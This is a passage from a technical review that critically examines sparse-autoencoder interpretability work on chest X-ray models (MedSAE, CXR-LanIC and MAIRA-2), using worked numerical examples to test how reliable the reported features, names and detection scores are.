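In October 2025, Renzulli and colleagues checked SAE features against labels and images, without generating reports. Their system, MedSAE, decomposes the embeddings of MedCLIP, a model that places radiographs and sentences from radiology reports in a shared space. They tested whether the embeddings of two images combine additively, whether each feature tracks one label, and whether a second model can name the features.

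### An embedding trained on the same 14 labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained MedCLIP on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. MedCLIP learns to match images and sentences that share findings, whereas models of this type usually learn to match each image with its own report. Each image and each sentence gets a list of the labels that apply to it, and the training target is the cosine similarity between the two lists (1 if identical, 0 if they share no labels). An image labelled with oedema and effusion has a target of 0.71 with a sentence about effusion alone, and 0 with a sentence about a fracture. The targets are then rescaled across each batch.

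MedCLIP's training labels are the same 14 that Renzulli and colleagues later compared with MedSAE's features. This gave MedSAE an advantage over SAE-Rad, whose encoder was trained without reports or labels. But MedCLIP's training doesn't reward distinguishing a pacemaker from a feeding tube, because both count as "Support Devices". The images are also only 224 by 224 pixels, so if one spans 40 cm, a 1 cm nodule is less than six pixels wide.

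Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether MedCLIP, without further training, could pick the right finding from five common ones. The version that Renzulli and colleagues used was right 55% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The five did not include fractures or lung lesions, so the test doesn't measure how well the embeddings encode them.

That version is MedCLIP-ResNet, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. Renzulli and colleagues trained a standard SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty) on CheXpert's training images, with 8,192 features, 16 times the embedding size. It explained 98% of the variance with about 16 features (0.20%) active per image. About 30% of the features were dead, leaving about 5,700 in use. SAE-Rad explained only 84.3% with a similar number of active features. MedCLIP's embeddings may be easier to reconstruct, since embeddings from a model trained to match 14 labels probably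 vary in fewer ways.

### Do two images add up?

An SAE assumes that an embedding is a sum of directions. To check this, Renzulli and colleagues borrowed a test from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. It places one image in the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another in the bottom right quarter, and computes embeddings for the composite and for each original. It then looks for the two weights that best rebuild the composite's embedding:

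$$w_a\mathbf{z}_a+w_b\mathbf{z}_b\approx\mathbf{z}_{ab}$$

If embeddings are additive, both weights should be near 0.5, and the rebuilt vector should point in the same direction as the real one (a cosine near 1). Bhalla and colleagues tested the general-purpose model CLIP on ordinary photographs and found average weights between 0.42 and 0.48, with a spread of about 0.09, and a cosine of about 0.76. For MedCLIP, Renzulli and colleagues found a cosine of 0.97, but the weights had a spread of 0.32.

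The cosine looks impressive, but chest radiographs resemble one another far more than photographs do, and their embeddings may all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose every embedding is a shared vector of length 5 plus an individual part of length 1, with all the individual parts at right angles. Two unrelated images then have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96. If the composite's individual part has nothing to do with either original, the best combination of the two still reaches

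$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{25.5\times 26}}\approx 0.97$$

In this example, the cosine is 0.97 even though nothing specific to the two images is additive. Nearly parallel embeddings would also explain the large spread in the weights, because one image can then replace the other and many pairs of weights fit about equally well. The result is compatible with additive embeddings, but it would be much stronger evidence if the cosine were well above the cosine for unrelated images.

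The test also differs from the clinical question of detecting two findings in one chest, because it places two separate chest images in opposite corners of a canvas, where they never overlap. In a single chest, one finding can obscure another. For example, an effusion can hide the edge of an enlarged heart.

### Correlation and entropy

For the label test, Renzulli and colleagues assembled a balanced set from CheXpert with 200 images for each class, so a rare label such as fracture counts as much as effusion. They computed the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between the activation of each feature $i$ and the presence of each label $j$. They then turned the absolute correlations of a feature into shares and computed the entropy of those shares:

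$$p_{i,j}=\frac{|\rho_{i,j}|}{\sum_k|\rho_{i,k}|},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{i,j}\log_2 p_{i,j}$$

Take a feature and only four labels. If it correlates at 0.6 with effusion, 0.2 with oedema, 0.1 with cardiomegaly and 0.1 with fracture, the correlations add up to 1 and are already shares. The entropy is

$$0.6\times 0.74+0.2\times 2.32+2\times 0.1\times 3.32\approx 1.57$$

A feature that correlates equally with all four labels has an entropy of 2, and one that correlates with a single label has an entropy of 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is about 3 for the feature in the example.

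The average entropy was 2.25 for SAE features and 2.38 for the raw coordinates of MedCLIP's embeddings, out of a maximum of 3.81 for 14 labels. These averages are equivalent to an even spread over about 4.8 labels for SAE features and 5.2 for raw coordinates. This is an improvement of less than a tenth, and still far from one feature per finding. Even this small gain may be overstated, because Renzulli and colleagues trained several SAEs and chose the one with the lowest average entropy on this same set of images.

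As a measure of purity, entropy ignores the size of the correlations, so a feature with correlations of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 also scores 1.57. With 2,800 images, correlations of about 0.02 arise by chance.

A perfect feature can score badly too. Suppose each image has exactly one of the four labels, in equal numbers, and a feature is active on every effusion image and no others. Its correlation is 1 with effusion and −1/3 with each of the other labels, because an image with another finding can't have an effusion. The formula drops the minus signs, so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the entropy is 1.79, which is worse than the impure feature above. With 14 such labels, a perfect feature would score 2.85, worse than the average raw coordinate of MedCLIP. Real patients often have several findings, which changes these numbers, but a lower entropy doesn't always mean a cleaner feature.

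The correlations also understate how well a feature detects a finding that is more specific than the labels. If a quarter of the 200 device images show a pacemaker, and no other images do, a feature that is on for every pacemaker image and off for all others would correlate at only 0.49 with "Support Devices".

### Naming and detection by MedGemma

Matching features to labels can only identify findings that someone has already listed, so Renzulli and colleagues also had a model describe what each feature responds to. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, an open model from Google that takes images and text, compressed to four bits per parameter to save memory. MedGemma's training data include 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

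For each feature, MedGemma received 30 radiographs: the 15 that activate the feature most and 15 from the middle of the ranking. This improves on SAE-Rad, which named features using only the reports of the top ten images. In work with language models, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples are specific but fit weaker activations poorly, so including mid-ranked images should help.

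The detection test then used 30 random images that activate the feature and 30 that don't. MedGemma received the description and marked each image as a match or not. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Any activation above 0.0000001 counted as active, so some of the "active" images may barely show whatever the feature tracks.

Renzulli and colleagues report 21 different descriptions with an accuracy of 70% or more for the SAE features, and two for the raw coordinates. This difference comes largely from the size of the SAE's dictionary. The 21 descriptions amount to 0.37% of about 5,700 live features, and the two amount to 0.39% of 512 coordinates. The SAE's true rate may be higher, since the paper's table omits duplicate descriptions.

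With so many candidates, some would also pass by luck. If MedGemma had guessed at random for all 5,700 features, about eight would have reached 42 correct answers out of 60 (70%). Luck can't explain all 21 passing descriptions, because eleven of them scored at least 44, and guessing would produce only about one score that high. The best scored 82%. The ten descriptions at 70% to 72% are much less certain, and a second test on new images would show which of them pass again.

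### The 21 descriptions by finding

The table below groups the published descriptions by the findings they mention. The last column counts descriptions that mention only that finding, apart from details such as its side or likely cause. "Infiltrates" is a loose term for hazy or patchy whitening of the lungs.

| Finding | Descriptions that mention it | With no other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary oedema | 7, plus 2 as a possible cause | 1 |
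| Pleural effusion | 5 | 3 |
| Infiltrates | 4 | 3 |
| Enlarged heart | 4 | 0 |
| Lines, tubes or cardiac devices | 4 | 0 |
| Normal radiograph | 2 | 2 |
| Consolidation | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 1 | 0 |
| Atelectasis | 0 | 0 |
| Nodule, mass or fracture | 0 | 0 |

Most of these findings are large and change the appearance of much of the chest. None of the descriptions mentions a nodule, a mass or a fracture. This fits the pattern in SAE-Rad's published examples, but the table covers only the features that passed MedGemma's test, and a fracture feature could exist among the thousands that failed.

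The absence of atelectasis is more surprising, because it is more common in CheXpert than an enlarged heart and was one of the five findings on which Wang, Wu and colleagues tested MedCLIP. Frequency alone evidently does not ensure a match. Atelectasis often looks like other kinds of whitening, so a feature that tracks it might have been described as something like "lung opacity".

Because the table omits duplicate descriptions, it is hard to tell how many features correspond to each finding. If ten features had all been described as "pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly", the table would list that description only once. Some near-duplicates remain. One feature is described as a right-sided effusion "with possible loculations" (pockets of trapped fluid), and another as a right-sided effusion "with loculations". The 21 descriptions therefore cover considerably fewer than 21 distinct findings,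 and the full list of passing features might be even more concentrated on oedema and effusion.

### Compound names

Eleven of the 21 descriptions combine findings that a radiologist would list separately. No description mentions an enlarged heart without oedema or congested vessels, and none mentions a device without some disease. The description closest to a pacemaker alone is "Cardiac device placement and associated pulmonary edema". The only description that covers pneumothorax is of a severe case with air under the skin and "multiple lines/tubes in place". Since doctors treat a large pneumothorax with a chest drain, that feature might respond to the drain, the air, or both.

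These names are weak evidence that the SAE didn't fully separate the findings. Heart failure causes both an enlarged heart and oedema, so the two may have merged into one feature, as the pacemaker and effusion did in the toy case. But MedGemma may have included a companion finding that appears in the sample images and has no effect on the activation. The naming prompt's instructions to be as specific as possible, and "precise and creative", also encourage extra detail.

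A description can get a good detection score even when half of it is irrelevant to the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to oedema, but its description is "oedema with cardiomegaly". If 70% of the images that activate the feature also show an enlarged heart, and only 5% of the inactive ones show both findings, a judge that applied the description perfectly would be right on 82.5% of a balanced set. A more direct check is to use CheXpert's labels to compare the feature's activation on images with oedema alone, an enlarged heart alone, both, and neither.

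The sides named in the descriptions raise a similar doubt. Seven descriptions mention a side, and in six it is the right. But Wang, Wu and colleagues randomly flipped training images left to right half of the time without changing their labels, so the training did little to teach MedCLIP to distinguish a right effusion from a left one. The embedding may still contain some information about the side, or MedGemma may have added the sides.

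### One model as namer and judge

MedGemma both writes the descriptions and applies them to new images, so the score can miss mistakes it makes in both steps. If it mistakes skin folds for the edge of a collapsed lung, it will describe a skin-fold feature as "pneumothorax", then find "pneumothorax" in new images with skin folds, and the description will score well. A high score shows that MedGemma applies its own description consistently, not that the description is medically correct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, which studies CT and MRI, reduces this problem by using an independent language model as the judge.

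MedGemma also makes mistakes reading chest radiographs, so a perfect feature can still fail the test. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gives its F1 scores on CheXpert as 62.7 for cardiomegaly, 59.5 for effusion, 49.0 for atelectasis, 44.3 for oedema and 31.4 for consolidation. MedGemma's developers also tested it on pneumothorax and fracture in another dataset, but their list of chest X-ray classification tasks doesn't include nodules or masses. If MedGemma recognised, say, 40% of nodules and correctly cleared 90% of other images, a feature that tracked nodules exactly would score 65% and fall below the cutoff.

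The lack of small findings in the table could come from MedCLIP, the SAE or the judge. Judge errors don't explain everything, since MedGemma does slightly better on atelectasis than on oedema, yet oedema dominates the table. Measuring the judge's accuracy on each finding first would help separate these causes. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of the successor model on all 14 CheXpert labels, which would be a starting point.

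The finer details in the descriptions, such as severity and location, deserve even less trust. Four of the 21 MedSAE descriptions use the word "severe", and one places a consolidation in the right upper lobe. *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that take images and text, including MedGemma 1.5, on seven common findings. Most could tell reasonably well whether a finding was present, but accuracy fell sharply when they had to judge its outline, location or severity.

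No radiologist checked the descriptions. Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge that medical experts need to do so, and that the names depend on which images activate a feature most. Their published code includes a second naming method, which compares features with words from a medical vocabulary in MedCLIP's shared space. If the two methods agreed, a name would be less likely to come from MedGemma alone, but it could still reflect MedCLIP's errors. A blinded radiologist could test the names more reliably by repeating MedGemma's task on the 30 active and 30 inactive images for each of the 21 features, 1,260 in all.

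## Explaining a diagnostic classifier: CXR-LanIC

CXR-LanIC, which Yiming Tang and colleagues released in October 2025 and later revised, decomposes a classifier, whereas SAE-Rad and MedSAE decompose an embedding that summarises the whole radiograph. The classifier predicts five findings (cardiomegaly, pleural effusion, pulmonary oedema, consolidation and atelectasis), and the goal is to break each prediction down into patterns that a radiologist could check. CXR-LanIC reports about 5,000 patterns, which are not yet named. The network that finds them receives the radiologist's report as well as the image, so some patterns may reflect the report's text rather than the image.

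### The case for a task-trained model

CXR-LanIC argues that features from a model trained to diagnose will be more clinically relevant than features from a general embedding. This is plausible because an SAE favours whatever varies most among its inputs. Suppose pacemakers contribute 1 to the variance of a general embedding and consolidation contributes 0.01. An SAE then reduces its error far more by learning the pacemaker direction. A classifier trained to detect consolidation might multiply the consolidation direction by 10 and the pacemaker direction by 0.1. Variance grows with the square of the multiplier, so in the classifier's hidden layer consolidation would contribute 1 and pacemakers 0.01.

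The team did not test this by comparing its patterns with features from a general embedding. The closest test is in *How does My Model Fail?*, in which Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025) trained a classifier to spot physical errors, such as distorted hands, in AI-generated pictures. They then counted the features for which at least 95% of the activating images contained an error. These made up 6.5% of the features of an ordinary SAE and 12.7% of those of a transcoder, the kind of network CXR-LanIC uses. That supports the argument, but 2,522 of the 3,410 pictures their annotators labelled contained an error, so errors were far more common than most chest findings are.

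Other work on concept bottleneck models, classifiers that must decide through a layer of human-readable concepts, gives mixed evidence on whether the concepts should come from a model already trained on the task. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) took its concepts from such a model and reports better accuracy than earlier designs that used equally few concepts per decision. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) started from the general model CLIP and used a language model to discard concepts irrelevant to the task. Its classifier averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 image collections, against 87.38% for a linear probe on the full CLIP embedding. The gap was wider on skin tumours, the medical collection (81.39% against 83.18%). Filtering general features may therefore provide much of the benefit expected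 from task training.

### From the classifier to 5,000 patterns

The classifier turns each radiograph into 512 numbers with the image encoder of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million image and text pairs from biomedical papers. A three-layer network then predicts the findings from those numbers. The team used 205,845 training images from MIMIC-CXR and 28,648 test images, with no patient in both sets. The labels came from the impression, the summary at the end of a radiology report.

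The classifier's average accuracy is 0.88, slightly above the roughly 0.85 that a program would get by always answering "absent", if blank labels count as negative. That baseline comes from the MIMIC-CXR counts given earlier, in which the five findings are positive in 15.3% of studies on average. The team gives no scores for the individual findings.

To find patterns, the team used transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed these as sparse stand-ins for a layer of a language model. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output. CXR-LanIC's version is

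$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{\mathrm{enc}}[\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{image}},\mathbf{e}_{\mathrm{report}}]+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{t}}=W^{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where the brackets join the image embedding and the report embedding into one vector of 1,024 numbers, and $\mathbf{t}$ is the vector in the classifier's last hidden layer. Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{t}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{t}}$. Each transcoder has 15,000 units, of which 32 stay active per image, so the average unit is active on about 0.2% of images.

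The team trained 100 transcoders from different random starting points, each on a random 95% of the training images. This gave 1.5 million candidate units, of which about one in 300 remained after three filtering steps. The ten images that activate a unit most, and their reports, had to resemble one another. The unit had to be active on between 0.1% and 50% of images. Finally, the team reviewed units manually, giving priority to patterns related to the five findings or to specific anatomy.

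| Category | Patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary (lung tissue) | 1,500 | 30% |
| Structural (anatomical landmarks) | 1,200 | 24% |
| Cardiac | 800 | 16% |
| Pleural | 600 | 12% |
| Artefact (technical problems) | 500 | 10% |
| Device | 400 | 8% |

The 5,000 patterns probably include duplicates, because any two transcoders were trained on largely the same images and the team describes no step that merges repeated patterns. The total would be 5,000 even if every transcoder had found the same 50 good patterns.

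The breakdown also raises doubts about how relevant the patterns are to the classifier's five target findings. Landmarks, artefacts and devices, none of which are targets, account for 2,100 patterns (42%). The classifier may use these cues as shortcuts, or they may just occur alongside the findings in the data. The breakdown doesn't show how many patterns correspond to each finding.

### Predictions as weighted sums

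For a new case, CXR-LanIC averages each pattern's activation across the ensemble, removes weak activations and keeps 15 to 30 patterns. The averaging step is puzzling, since unit 7 of one transcoder has no particular relation to unit 7 of another, and the team doesn't explain how it matched them. A separate logistic regression for each finding then computes

$$P(\text{finding})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j a_j)}}$$

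where $a_j$ is the activation of pattern $j$ and $w_j$ its weight. An L1 penalty on the weights leaves 20 to 50 patterns for each finding.

This design is appealing because it shows what each pattern contributes. Suppose the effusion model has a bias of −1.8, a weight of 1.5 for a blunted costophrenic angle and a weight of 0.6 for a chest tube. A patient with both patterns at strength 1 gets a sum of 0.3 and a probability of 57%. Without the tube, the sum is −0.3 and the probability is 43%. A doctor could see that the tube raised the probability above 50% and discount its contribution.

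However, the logistic regression is a new classifier trained on the same labels. Its weights explain its own predictions exactly, but they don't show how the original classifier reached its diagnosis. The two classifiers could give a patient the same diagnosis for different reasons.

### Words or pixels

In CXR-LanIC, the report helps determine the feature activations, whereas SAE-Rad computed them from the image alone and used reports only to name the features. CXR-LanIC's text input includes the impression, which is also the source of the labels. A transcoder can therefore learn to respond to the word "effusion" in a report, and the logistic regression can use that response to predict a label that a program derived from the same word.

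The classifier never receives the report, so $\mathbf{t}$ depends only on the image. But the transcoder's encoder is a single linear step, which may be too simple to reproduce a three-layer network from the image embedding. The report's words are easier to use because they reveal the labels that the classifier learned to predict. Suppose estimates of the classifier's effusion signal have an error variance of 0.5 from the image and 0.1 from the report. If the errors are independent, the best weighted combination gives the report five times as much weight as the image.

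For example, a visible effusion might add 0.4 to a unit's activation, and the word "effusion" might add 0.9. If the unit must reach 0.8 to be among the 32 that stay active, the word alone is enough but the visible effusion alone is not.

| Patient | Activation before TopK | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion on the image and in the report | 1.3 | Yes |
| Effusion on the image only | 0.4 | No |
| Effusion in the report only | 0.9 | Yes |

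The unit activates only when the word "effusion" is in the report, but its strongest examples would all show effusions, so a radiologist would reasonably conclude that it detects them on images. The consistency filter could make this problem worse, because the team judged consistency partly by the similarity of the report excerpts, and a unit that responds to a stock phrase would score very well.

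High accuracy wouldn't rule this out. De Santis and colleagues describe a related problem in concept bottleneck models, where the concept layer carries information about the diagnosis beyond what the concept names mean. They cite earlier work in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. CXR-LanIC also has a practical problem, since a new radiograph has no report until someone has read it.

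The remedy is to retrain the transcoders on the image embedding alone, with everything else unchanged. Patterns that reappear with much the same activating images don't depend on the text. If most of the 5,000 patterns disappeared, they probably depended heavily on the reports. The classifier might still use a finding whose pattern disappeared, because the linear encoder may be unable to extract that finding from the image embedding. Comparing the logistic regression's accuracy on each finding with and without reports would show how much the text contributes to the predictions.

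One could also check this without retraining, by pairing each image with another patient's report and seeing which units change. The unit in the table would activate for a clear chest X-ray paired with a report of effusion.

The group had already published a method that might allow an image-only version. In *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025) describe training an image-only network to reproduce the activations of a network that uses both images and text. This method would let CXR-LanIC run without a report, but it is a weaker test of where a pattern comes from. If a unit responds to the word "pneumothorax", the image-only network could reproduce its activations by detecting chest drains.

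### Unfinished steps and conflicting details

The team planned to have Claude 4.5 Sonnet name each pattern using the images that activated it most strongly and excerpts from their reports. The same model would then check whether the patterns cited for a patient were visible and supported the diagnosis, and radiologists would assess 100 test cases. The results include none of these steps, and names such as "blunting of costophrenic angle" are only examples of what the descriptions might look like. CXR-LanIC therefore provides no evidence yet that findings are recovered in the named sense. Even a finished list of names would need testing because, as De Santis and colleagues put it, a concept's name is only a hypothesis about what the unit does.

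For an earlier system in the same work on language-grounded encoders, Tang and colleagues trained 100 SAEs on joint image and report embeddings from MIMIC-CXR and AI-generated radiographs, and kept 899 patterns. Two radiologists agreed with 74% of the descriptions they checked against activating images. But they had no matching set of inactive images for comparison, and a broad description such as "evidence for pulmonary opacities" would fit many other hospital radiographs too, so the 74% agreement doesn't show that the descriptions distinguish one pattern from another.

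Several details of CXR-LanIC also differ between the description of the method and the account of the experiments, or within one of them.

| Detail | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder for the transcoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | BiomedCLIP |
| Numbers the transcoder predicts | 512 | 14 |
| Findings the logistic regression predicts | 14 | 5 |
| Images used to rank a unit's activations | 1,000 | The whole training set |
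| Patterns kept | 500 to 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Consistency test | A language model agrees on at least 80% of new examples | Inspection and similar report excerpts |

If a transcoder predicts only 14 numbers, 32 active units are more than enough to produce any combination of them, so sparsity does little to make each unit represent one thing. The consistency test matters because its stricter version depends on a naming step the team had not carried out. It is also unclear how the team sorted patterns into categories, since the method assigns each category from the pattern's written description.

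### Can a classifier for five common findings reveal rare ones?

CXR-LanIC states that its ensemble ensures coverage of rare but important findings such as pneumothorax, but reports no test of this. Whether it is true depends on why a single transcoder would miss the finding. If each has an independent 2% chance of learning a pneumothorax unit, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. But if pneumothorax has no effect on the classifier's hidden layer, a unit for it doesn't help any transcoder predict that layer, however many are trained. The ensemble also doesn't add examples of pneumothorax, because every transcoder draws on the same images.

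Training on the five common findings doesn't directly teach the classifier to represent pneumothorax, but the classifier might still do so indirectly. The image encoder may pass on information that the later layers don't fully discard, or pneumothorax may help predict one of the five, since a collapsed lung often comes with atelectasis. A linear probe for pneumothorax would show whether the hidden layer retains this information, but a successful probe would still need to be checked to see whether it was detecting the chest drains that often accompany the finding. If the team instead trained the classifier on all 14 labels, as some of the conflicting details might suggest, pneumothorax and fracture would be direct targets and the claim would be more plausible.

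The filters are another obstacle. In a sample of 1,000 images, the average unit is active on about two, so its ten strongest examples would include about eight on which it is inactive. A unit that perfectly tracked a finding present in three of the 1,000 images would have seven unrelated images in its top ten and would probably fail the consistency test. Ranking all 205,845 training images would largely solve this, since about 600 of them would show the finding. But the 0.1% minimum activation rate would still remove units for anything present in fewer than about 206 images, and the manual review favoured the five common findings.

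To find features for rare errors in generated pictures, the group trained a classifier on those errors, starting with 300 examples. Tang and colleagues explain that ordinary discovery depends on a pattern being frequent enough in the training data. Their intuition is that task-related patterns are more prevalent in task-related models. By that reasoning, someone looking for pneumothorax features should train the classifier on pneumothorax.

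In one published example from the earlier chest X-ray system, the radiology report describes effusions at both lung bases, a pigtail catheter in the right lower chest, and a possible small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung. The four patterns listed for this patient cover opacities, chest tubes and catheters, central venous catheters, and airspace opacities or atelectasis. They miss both a subtle finding, the possible pneumothorax, and a common one, the effusions, even though the report names both.

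## Features inside a report-writing model: MAIRA-2

In July 2025, Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE on the internal vectors of the report-writing model MAIRA-2. They found well-scored features for rib fractures, emphysema and other findings missing from the published features of SAE-Rad and MedSAE. But it is even harder here than in CXR-LanIC to tell whether a feature reflects the image or the text, because nearly all of the SAE's training data are vectors for words. The features show that MAIRA-2 represents these findings while it processes a report, but not that it detects them on the radiograph.

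### Vectors for words

MAIRA-2 joins RAD-DINO to Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Its prompt can contain up to three images, the previous report and the indication. Vicuna processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or an image patch. In every layer it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and it uses each token's final vector to predict the next token. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

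Bouzid and colleagues took their training vectors from layer 15, about halfway through the network. Each image fills 1,369 tokens, so in one published example with three images, 4,107 of the 4,348 tokens come from images. The researchers kept only the last token of each image and removed the fixed instructions, which left 176 tokens in that example. The 158,555 studies yielded 34.7 million training vectors, about 219 per study. With at most three images per study, no more than about 1.4% of the vectors come from image tokens. According to Microsoft Research's *Model Card for MAIRA-2-SAE*, the training data exclude image tokens altogether, which would change the training set only slightly.

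The vectors for words still contain information about the image, since MAIRA-2 could not otherwise describe it. They also contain information from the previous report, the indication, and the findings section up to that word. A radiologist wrote that findings section, because Bouzid and colleagues used MAIRA-2's training text instead of reports it had generated. For example, a radiologist may have written "healed rib fractures" about an image on which MAIRA-2 can't detect any fracture. The vector for "fractures" can then contain the diagnosis even if the image embedding does not, because MAIRA-2 has received the diagnosis as text.

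The few image tokens are an exception, because the published prompt puts the images before any clinical text. A feature that distinguished broken from intact ribs at those tokens would therefore have to draw on the images.

### A nested SAE with its groups reversed

The SAE has 16,384 features, four times the length of the vectors, and an average of 256 are active per token. SAE-Rad had about 14 active per image. Bouzid and colleagues used a nested SAE, which divides the dictionary into groups and reconstructs the vector several times, first from one group alone and then with each further group added. Apart from a small term that revives dead features, the loss is

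$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{g=1}^{5}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\big(W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{1:m_g}\mathbf{h}_{1:m_g}+\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}\big)\Big\|_2^2$$

where $m_g$ is the number of features in the first $g$ groups.

This design addresses a weakness of ordinary SAEs. A large dictionary can replace one general feature, such as "effusion", with many narrow ones, such as "small left effusion" and "large right effusion". A small first group doesn't have room for all the narrow versions, so it has to learn the general one, and later groups can add the detail.

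However, Bouzid and colleagues accidentally ordered the groups in reverse, with the largest first. The smallest set of features that had to reconstruct the vectors on its own therefore contained 8,192 features instead of 1,024, which greatly weakened the pressure to learn general features. They report that this seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. It may also have contributed to duplicates. Among the 61 features with a detection score above 0.85, they noticed seven apparent repetitions, including two features both named "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high).

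### Detection scores

GPT-4o, a general language model, named each feature from 50 excerpts of text. Half came from the top tenth of the feature's activations and half from tokens where the feature was inactive. Each excerpt contained all the text up to the token and the next 100 characters. GPT-4o then used the name to predict whether the feature would activate on excerpts from other patients.

This produced names and scores for 16,299 features, or 99.5% of the dictionary. Only 288 (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance, which is correct for a judge that guesses "yes" or "no" with equal probability but not for one that always answers "yes".

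A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless. If a name is so narrow that the judge recognises only 30% of the active excerpts, but never accepts an inactive one, the F1 is 0.46 even though 65% of the answers are right. A specific feature can also be given a vague name. Seventeen features have the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings" and a score of 0.50, and that description fits a large share of hospital reports.

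A high score can also mislead, because inactive excerpts are often easy to reject. Suppose a feature responds only to old, healed rib fractures but is named "rib fractures". The judge would accept all the active excerpts, and few of the inactive ones would mention ribs, so the score would be nearly perfect. Inactive excerpts about fresh fractures would show that the name is too broad. Bouzid and colleagues suggest adding such harder examples.

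The best features cover a wide range of subjects:

| Subject | Examples, with detection F1 |
|---|---|
| Devices and surgery | Surgical clips 0.96, pigtail catheters 0.95, central line with exact position 0.92, pacemaker 0.85 |
| Pleural effusion | Blunted costophrenic angles 0.86, effusion 0.84 |
| Heart and lung vessels | Enlarged heart 0.86, vascular congestion or oedema 0.86 |
| Atelectasis | Linear atelectasis 0.94, atelectasis in general 0.88 (two features) |
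| Aorta | Tortuous aorta 0.93, calcified aortic arch 0.89 |
| Other findings | Raised hemidiaphragm 0.97, emphysema 0.92, scoliosis 0.90, rib fractures 0.89, pleural scarring 0.89 |
| Change over time | Change in disease since the last image 0.79, no comparison with earlier images 0.79 |
| Writing style | The word "however" 0.88, "possible" or "possibly" 0.86, telephoning the result to a colleague 0.86 |

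These scores come from the appendix, where some figures differ from those in the main text. For example, the main text lists 0.93 for the "however" feature. The appendix also lists the dictionary as eight times the length of the vectors, but it was four times, according to both the poster and the model card. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusions.

Devices and signs of surgery account for more than 30 of the 74 features that Bouzid and colleagues shortlisted for steering. None of the shortlisted features has a lung nodule or mass in its name. The shortlist is a selection of high-scoring and frequent features, so a nodule or mass feature could exist elsewhere in the dictionary.

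### Rib fractures in reports and on radiographs

If the SAE had recovered rib fractures and emphysema from images, that would be the clearest exception so far to the pattern in SAE-Rad and MedSAE. But a finding that is subtle on a radiograph is no harder to detect in text. A faint break in one rib covers far less of the image than a large effusion does, though a report can describe either in a few words.

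A feature can score well without tracking anything visible in the image. The feature for telephoning a result scores 0.86, the same as the one for an enlarged heart. Another, which scores 0.72, tracks shortness of breath as the reason for the examination. One of the atelectasis features is named "Mentions and descriptions of atelectasis", which refers to text rather than to the image.

GPT-4o named the features without seeing the images, and Microsoft Research acknowledges that the names are "necessarily limited" as a result. The excerpts showed each image only as a tag, and double brackets marked the token to explain. Two features received names about image tags in double brackets, with scores of 0.91 and 0.88. These features probably just mark where an image ends. A random sample of 500,000 tokens would contain at most about 6,800 image tokens, and the appendix lists the two features as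 active on 5,185 and 5,661 tokens. If those counts come from that sample, both features activate on most images. Even so, a name like this could hide a feature for something visible in the image, because GPT-4o had only the tag to describe.

The same counts suggest that the rib-fracture feature depends on particular passages. Fractures are labelled in 1.7% of MIMIC-CXR studies, so about 8,500 of the 500,000 tokens should come from patients with a fracture, but the feature is active on only 1,123. This is weak evidence, because MAIRA-2 could detect a fracture on the image and activate the feature only when about to mention the fracture.

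Bouzid and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the radiologist's findings in place of the image, but this didn't increase the number of interpretable features. They point out that many excerpts already contained part of that text.

A more direct experiment would measure the feature before the word "fracture" can appear. One could give MAIRA-2 radiographs with and without rib fractures, leave out the previous report, use the same indication for every case, and compare the feature's activations just before the findings section begins. Any difference would have to come from the images, although it could reflect other visible traits of patients who break ribs rather than the fractures themselves. The difference might be small, since the linear probe on RAD-DINO's embeddings did poorly on rib fractures.

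### Steering by name

Bouzid and colleagues then tested whether the features are causal. They steered with each feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$,

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

with $\alpha=10$ to strengthen the concept and $\alpha=-10$ to weaken it, and had MAIRA-2 write reports for 7,906 validation studies. They tested 67 features. Most had a detection score above 0.85, and the researchers added others by hand after early results suggested that frequent features were easier to steer. They were looking for the best case, so a typical feature would probably do worse.

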